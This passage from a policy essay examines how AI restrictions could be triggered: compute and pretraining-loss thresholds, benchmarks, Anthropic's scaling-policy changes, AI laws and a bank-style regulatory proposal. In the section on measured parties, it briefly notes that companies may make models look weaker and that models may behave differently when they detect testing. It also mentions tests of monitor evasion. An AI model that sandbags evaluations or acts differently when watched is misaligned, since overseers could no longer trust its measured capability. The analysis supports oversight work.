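What researchers can test is whether each indicator predicts the next one down the table.

### What compute thresholds miss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California's SB 53, which regulates the largest developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Such thresholds are attractive because a developer knows the figure before training starts, and because outsiders can at least partly check the chips and electricity it depends on.

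The weakness of compute thresholds is that the same amount of compute produces more capability every year. Epoch AI studied 231 language models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that required 10²⁶ operations would require only 10²⁵ after about 27 months. Models below a fixed threshold therefore become steadily more capable, while a regulator who lowers the threshold to keep up will regulate more and more small developers.

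Frontier models began to fall below the 10²⁶ compute threshold sooner than many people expected. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Anthropic had supported that figure as a starting point for SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

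According to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish clarified that the low figure covers all stages of training, so later training does not explain it. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The disclosure therefore shows that the threshold misses some frontier models, though perhaps not the most powerful ones.

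David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations could impose costs on smaller developers and so favour better-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that, by his figures, leading models use about 100 times as much compute. Sacks and McCandlish disagree about where to draw the line partly because they describe the frontier differently. If leading models use 10²⁷ operations, a 10²⁵ cutoff also covers many models behind the frontier, but if some leading models use less than 10²⁶, the cutoff leaves little margin below them.

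A compute threshold also does not count computation used after training. A developer can improve a finished model's performance by letting it work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. The total also does not show what the model was trained on, whether poetry or virology.

### Pretraining loss and the proposal for shared limits

Pretraining loss comes a step closer to capability, because it measures what the compute achieved. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In later stages, mainly reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good results, such as code that runs. The loss is measured on the raw model, before those later stages. If the test text has N tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it, then

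loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens at every step. A loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for how well its models predict internal OpenAI code that had been kept out of training. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so progress in prediction is the best guide to progress in general. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results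 in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

Pachocki wanted developers to use the measure as a trigger. They would agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross the first one until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Pachocki named neither the first limit nor a date for it. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with a call for limits on how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. The threshold would then move over time, as it did when governments became desensitised in 2020, but here each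 move would require evidence that safeguards had improved.

Pretraining loss was changing quickly when the proposal was made. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Falling from 0.76 to the window of 0.68 to 0.70 would take about three years at the earlier pace and five or six months at the new one. A change in the trend can therefore remove most of the time that a limit seemed to leave for preparation.

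One explanation for the bend is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up, and it should flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape may partly be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text and that a change in how its models split text into tokens may have affected the figures. The data cover only a few models from one company, which is too little to determine which explanation is right.

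#### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve and a partial rebuttal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises the three drawbacks Kaplan finds in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the measured loss by arranging the training or formatting the test differently. A limit based on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

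The evidence for the first drawback combines OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
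| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's own index has risen by about 16.6 points a year at the frontier, so if the two scales are similar, the gap equals nearly a year of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the even larger gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

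A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. It would also have missed most of the recent advance. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because nearly all of the company's progress in that time came after pretraining. In Kaplan's terms, a model's loss sets a floor under its capability but not a ceiling. A low loss is therefore a reason for concern, but a model with a high loss may still be very capable.

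Kaplan's objection is strongest against a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" as well. How much a limit on loss could still achieve is an empirical question, and Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers an early answer. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of the base model behind each, and fitted

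capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models with equal losses, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points for the open-weight frontier as a whole. About 52% of progress would therefore have continued if loss had not changed. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' closed models. It might slow progress less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

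Ivanov's models also help address one of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI measured loss on code while training newer models more heavily on code. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages or miscellaneous text instead. OpenAI and Anthropic still each measure loss on their own private code, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Setting the same limit for both companies would require a shared test.

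Even with a perfect measure of loss, developers could not tell which abilities would appear at which value. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's scale any particular capability would fall. A developer whose model is approaching 0.70 knows that a new ability is probably coming, but not whether the model will be able to prove a theorem or break into a bank.

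### Do test results predict real effects?

Benchmarks measure the finished model, including what it learned from reinforcement learning. But a benchmark gives no warning while its questions are too hard for models, and it stops being useful a few years later, when the best models score near the maximum. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions published in 2020, the best model of that year scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%.

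*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links benchmarks into one scale. When the same models take two tests, their scores show how hard the tests are relative to each other, much as chess players who have never met can be ranked through shared opponents. The Epoch Capabilities Index grew out of this approach. A combined index stays useful longer than any single test, but its trend can depend on which tests it includes. Epoch AI checked four measures of capability for acceleration and found that three sped up around the time developers turned to reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning. The fourth, based on coding problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such constraints.

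A combined index can also miss differences that matter in use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. A trigger tied to the index would have treated the two models alike. Because the tasks and the grading came from a single research organisation, the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

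For dangerous capabilities, the gap between test results and real-world effects is harder to measure and more important. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) consists of practical questions about virology laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities correctly, and OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8%. A reader could conclude that a novice with such a model has better advice than most experts could give.

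Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that inference in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience either to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone. Participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
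|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in completing the workflow was far from significant (p = 0.76). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

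The trial is good evidence that a model's high score on written questions does not mean it will turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that the models of 2025 were harmless. The completion rates correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, and by a rough calculation, those numbers are compatible with AI nearly tripling the chance of finishing. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, which would matter to someone with more time and determination than a volunteer.

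Laboratory trials like this one are better indicators than written tests, but they are slower. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the last participant left the laboratory, and by then developers had released stronger models. A regulator that requires such a trial for every model will always be judging an earlier generation. If it accepts written tests instead, it will sometimes restrict models that would not have helped anyone do the laboratory work.

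### When the measured party has an interest in the score

A virus does not respond to being measured. A mayor who wants to reopen restaurants may distort the figures by testing fewer residents, but the infections continue and the hospitals eventually fill. An AI company, by contrast, can change both a model's test score and the underlying capability.

Companies normally gain from high test scores because customers and investors read the rankings. A company can train its model on questions like those in the test, or publish only the favorable results. The model then looks more capable than it is, and a trigger fires too early. But when a high score would trigger a restriction, a company that wants to avoid the restriction gains from making its model look weak. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to every word that contains one, so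 its loss is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model. No company would try anything so obvious, but subtler changes to the training data or the test format could also make a model look weaker than it is.

A company can also obey a limit honestly and still defeat its purpose. If developers respond to a cap on loss by relying more on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects, the past relationship between loss and capability will stop holding. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in monetary policy in the 1970s, when banks changed their behaviour in response to the authorities targeting a statistic. Case counts and hospital figures are less exposed to it, because a virus does not try to get around a limit.

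The models themselves may add to the difficulty, because they may behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them.

Several indicators are harder to manipulate than one. Kaplan proposes replacing a single cap on loss with a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company that suppressed its loss would still have to explain a high capability score. Someone also has to check the numbers. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that neither of OpenAI's two essays provides for outside verification, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories. A neighbouring country can often detect an outbreak that a government denies, because travellers carry the virus abroad, but nobody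 outside an AI company can observe the loss of an unreleased model unless the company gives them access.

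## AI restrictions triggered by capability

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first set of if-then commitments from an AI company. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. These commitments are the closest thing in AI to the preset hospital rules of 2020. They led companies to add safeguards in 2025, before any catastrophe. But in 2026 the strongest restrictions came from decisions that no threshold required, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

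### One commitment, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. It paired each capability threshold with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the default for all models.

| If a model could... | Then Anthropic had to apply... |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft |
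| Substantially help a state weapons programme | ASL-4 protection, which Anthropic had not yet defined |
| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security |
| Carry out sophisticated cyberattacks | No set safeguard, only "ongoing assessment" |

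For the weapons threshold in the first row, Anthropic compared what attackers with funding and up to a year could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. If Anthropic had instead compared each model with the best one already on sale, many small improvements could have added up to a large danger without any model crossing the threshold.

Full testing was due when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had fully tested. This meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, or six months of improvements after pretraining. The policy estimates that computing power grew 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold. At those rates, effective compute rises fourfold in just under seven months, so full testing was due about twice a year under either rule. The tests and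 the decision were supposed to take about another month. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the model or bypass its safeguards, so they also tested versions without safety training.

To leave a margin for error, the policy required Anthropic to show that a model was well below the threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This rule leads to more false alarms but fewer missed dangerous models. An earlier version of the policy also had a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large it should be.

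The ASL-3 deployment standard required filters and monitoring strong enough that realistic attackers would be highly unlikely to consistently extract seriously dangerous help. The security standard required protection against theft of the model's weights by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not by a state programme that targeted Anthropic specifically.

Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before going ahead, but didn't need approval from either. The chief executive therefore helped decide whether to restrict a product while also being responsible for the company's commercial success.

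If the safeguards were not ready, the same two people could approve temporary measures that gave equal protection, such as blocking certain answers or sending some questions to a weaker model. If that was not possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model, or delete its weights if it could not secure them. It would also stop training models of equal or greater capability until it met the ASL-3 security standard. The policy added that such steps "should rarely be necessary".

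In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

### Safeguards added under doubt in 2025

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model could help a novice build a weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) reported no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was OpenAI's threshold for high capability. OpenAI still treated the system as highly capable in biology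 and chemistry, as a precaution.

These triggers were preventive because they took effect before anyone had recorded the harm they were meant to prevent. Both companies still released their models, but with extra protection around biology and chemistry. This is closer to requiring masks in shops during a pandemic than to closing the shops.

In a post explaining its later change of policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had implemented the ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost, and that the commitment had led it to build more accurate filters. The low cost made caution easier, because even a high rate of false alarms is tolerable when a restriction does little harm.

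Nobody knows whether the May 2025 alarm was false. Anthropic's models pass most of the tests the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But a large laboratory trial it supported did not settle whether the risk is high.

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic had also changed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle model weights. It argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by defeating its filters than by theft. The argument is plausible. But unlike a health authority, which cannot make an outbreak smaller by redefining it, a company that writes its own commitment can make a deadline easier to meet by changing the requirements.

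### Restrictions that no threshold required

The next major restriction was much stronger and concerned a capability for which Anthropic had never set a threshold. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure important software. The eleven named partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws still unknown to a program's makers. Anthropic did not release the model to the public.

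Anthropic set the price for participants at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, adds that the company offered $100 million in usage credits and calls the arrangement a departure from how developers had previously released such models. The independent software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary because it was meant to give the software industry time to prepare.

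About 50 organisations had access at launch, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic was then extending access to about 150 more organisations, and it later introduced three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. However, the number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety gained, because a flaw remains dangerous until the software's makers have fixed it and users have installed the fix. If competitors trail by two to ten months, as the estimates for open-weight models suggest, the eight weeks between the launch and the expansion may have used up much of the head start.

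Anthropic's if-then commitments did not require any of this. Version 2.2 listed cyberattacks only as a subject for study, though it mentioned tiered access as a possible response. Williams and Freund note that Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer mentioned cyber operations, perhaps because Anthropic thought they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld its most capable model because of concerns about cyber operations.

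In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced a similar decision about research results. The two companies had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. No preset threshold required the restriction, because capability thresholds apply to models rather than findings.

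Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her argument and the case for Project Glasswing both depend on the fact that others will soon find the same flaws. A restriction of this kind is useful while defenders can use the information and attackers lack it.

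Both decisions were preventive, because the companies were responding to what their models could do rather than to attacks. The decisions show that people can respond sensibly to a danger even if they have set no threshold for it. However, outsiders cannot predict a discretionary decision or hold a company to it.

### The end of the pause commitment

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that language. It separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

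| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Temporary measures or, failing those, withdrawal of the model and a pause in training | No general duty to pause |
| Weapons help for people with basic training | ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at the highest AI research threshold | A recommendation to the industry |
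| Model equal to an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case about misalignment | No duty at this level |
| Public reporting | Summaries of test results and safeguards with each release | A risk report every three to six months and a published list of safety goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it is clearly ahead with a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor near that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will wait until it can make one as strong. It does not promise to delay when a close competitor is careless, the case that worries it most.

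#### Anthropic's reasons

One reason was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its case to outsiders was weak when it was itself unsure whether a model had crossed. Governments had also moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

A single company also could not meet the higher safeguards on its own. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

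The remaining reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because crossing it would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

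#### GovAI's assessment and the critics' case

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They expect that Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing anything like the new risk reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think honesty about real constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. In their view, invoking the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not.

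Their main reservation about the new system is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review is required only when a highly capable model's public report leaves out important information. Voluntary goals can still produce results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one of them, an automated system for finding ways round its weapons filters, almost three months early.

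Critics of the change object that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding, and that some made career decisions based on that belief. They also argue that a company that can rewrite a commitment whenever it likes has not committed itself to anything. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive and competitors keep going, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected those conditions.

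The critics are right about the purpose of a commitment, but the old policy's escape clause weakens their case because it would have let Anthropic continue in much the same circumstances. The change mainly removed the requirement that Anthropic invoke an exception to do so and admit that the danger was serious. Version 3.0 keeps part of this requirement. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors, it must explain its reasoning in the risk report. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

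#### A pause without a commitment

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic announced a pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a halt to the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the next model. Both accounts draw on *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive that also proposes principles for AI legislation. One of these principles, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement.

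The pause weakens the claim that a company without a binding promise will never stop. It also offers some evidence about competition, because Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. But investors may react differently to a year-long pause, or to one that lets a competitor take the lead.

### Desensitisation or a different failure?

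Anthropic's policy has changed many times since 2023, and several of the changes resemble the desensitisation of governments after the first wave of COVID-19.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The interval between full tests rises from three months to six, and the sixfold buffer goes |
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard stops covering sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | The threshold for a model equal to an entry-level researcher goes, along with the pause commitment |
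| July 2026 | The AI research threshold no longer counts a model that only offsets a slowdown in progress from other causes |

The February change is the best evidence for desensitisation. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but that confirming this was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold. The next threshold was a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so the signal had to reach a much higher level before any duty applied.

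But Anthropic kept the weapons threshold for people with basic training and its safeguards, and it made some rules stricter. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews.

Governments raised their thresholds after they had imposed lockdowns and seen the harm, whereas Anthropic dropped its pause commitment without ever having used it. Anthropic had made the commitment in 2023, when a pause was a remote possibility and therefore easy to promise, and reconsidered as the highest thresholds came closer.

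The two restrictions also benefit different people. A country that locks down protects mostly its own residents, even if its neighbours do nothing. A company that pauses bears nearly all the loss, while any reduction in catastrophic risk benefits everyone and may be small if its competitors continue. This is more like the problem of persuading each fishing boat to limit its catch than like lockdown fatigue. It also suggests a different remedy, since a rule that binds every company would address the competition problem but would not stop officials from growing indifferent to case numbers.

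Vague thresholds are a problem under either explanation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, says that the AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research and in a way that seems likely to cause further acceleration. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but the estimate is so uncertain that reasonable people could use it to argue either that the company had crossed the threshold or that it was nowhere near it.

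### What the law requires

Williams and Freund observe that company frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators adopted the practice of writing and publishing frameworks more than the promise to stop. The laws also rely on training compute rather than a named capability.

| Law | What triggers the duties | Main duties | Power to stop deployment |
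|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or designation by the European Commission | Notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties limited to developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents | None |
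| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same levels as in California | Publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | None |

None of these laws automatically stops a model from going on sale when it crosses a threshold. The EU's law comes closest. It requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company defines "acceptable" itself, but the Commission can challenge its reasoning.

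California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a company's published framework legally enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify catastrophic risks. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state could therefore penalise a company for breaking its own promise to pause only if the company had not withdrawn the promise first. Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for its legal duties, separate from its voluntary policy.

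The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition and made the law similar to California's. Developers' duties under the amended act begin on 1 January 2027.

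Disclosure can still help governments impose restrictions sooner. In 2020, governments that tested widely knew how many infections they had, so they could act after only a handful. Incident reports and risk assessments might do the same for AI if an agency has the staff to read them and the authority to act. In California and New York, that authority would have to come from another law.

### Thresholds that tighten when progress speeds up

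Under the delay formula, the highest safe threshold falls as growth speeds up, so a fixed threshold that was cautious when AI was improving slowly can trigger restrictions too late once progress accelerates. For example, if the response lag is 12 months and the doubling time drops from six months to three, the highest safe threshold falls from a quarter of the level people want to avoid to a sixteenth.

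In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, Mehta (2026) proposes rules for the models that AI companies use internally, which most current law does not regulate. The rules are modeled on Basel III, the banking standards that regulators adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. Basel III requires banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Regulators can also raise the requirement when lending across the economy grows unusually fast, and lower it when the boom ends.

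The basic measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk, a rough estimate of how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R,

where C is effective training compute, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users that it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. A Capability Surge Index would then track how fast this measure was rising across the leading companies, along with their results on dangerous-capability tests and on benchmarks for agents. When the index rose quickly, the regulator would require more testing, tighter isolation or slower deployment. When progress slowed, it could relax those requirements.

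Mehta gives an invented example in which C = 3 × 10²⁶ operations, A = 0.70 and R = 0.15, for an ECAR of about 3.2 × 10²⁵. Because the company has disclosed only part of what its agent can do, the regulator uses the upper estimates of 0.85 and 0.25 instead. This raises the ECAR to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. The company is therefore treated more strictly for withholding information, which it could have benefited from doing under a simple threshold.

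The proposal also gives less weight to safety testing by people who depend on the company or have little access to the model. In the example, testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but these count as only 588 of the required 1,000. The model also behaves too inconsistently under pressure, scoring 0.62 on a safety scale where the minimum is 0.75. The company must isolate the agent further, suspend its ability to write to software that other systems use, stop expanding its use and pay for independent tests.

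All these thresholds and weights are illustrative, and nobody has tried the system on a real model. Its index would also respond late, because it measures growth that has already happened. METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss appeared about nine months after the apparent change in trend. Regulators with direct access to company data could be quicker. Mehta would also tighten the rules at once after a dangerous test result, but that exception relies on the same uncertain tests that troubled Anthropic.

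The formula can also miss a build-up of risk across the whole industry, which the proposal is supposed to detect. It scores autonomy and reach relative to the leading system in the industry, so if every company gives its agents more freedom at the same pace, the values of A stay the same and ECAR rises only if training compute does.

Companies would have reasons to manipulate the figures too. Banks have reduced their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions for their internal models, and regulators responded by setting a minimum requirement based on a standard calculation. Mehta suggests using standard scoring tables and outside audits for the same purpose in AI. But auditors can check a bank's loans against its accounts, and they have no comparable records for checking capability. Companies that expect stricter rules during a surge might also hide their progress or rush to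 finish a model before the rules tighten.

The regulator would keep the final decision, as in banking, so if the index rose, officials would have to explain themselves in public but would not have to act. Mehta would start with a voluntary scheme run by two American agencies, neither of which can currently compel companies to report AI incidents. There would be less room for error than in finance, where a central bank can lend to failing banks during a panic, because no institution can reverse the damage from an AI system that has already spread.

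## AI restrictions triggered by visible harm

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, an AI chatbot, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both governments were reacting to harm that was already publicly visible, not to a test result or a capability threshold. Outside groups began counting the images within days, and their counts make it possible to measure how long each step of the response took and how much harm built up in the meantime.

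### The surge on X

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X. Anyone on X could ask Grok's account to alter a photo, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in ordinary photos, a practice known as "nudification". Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

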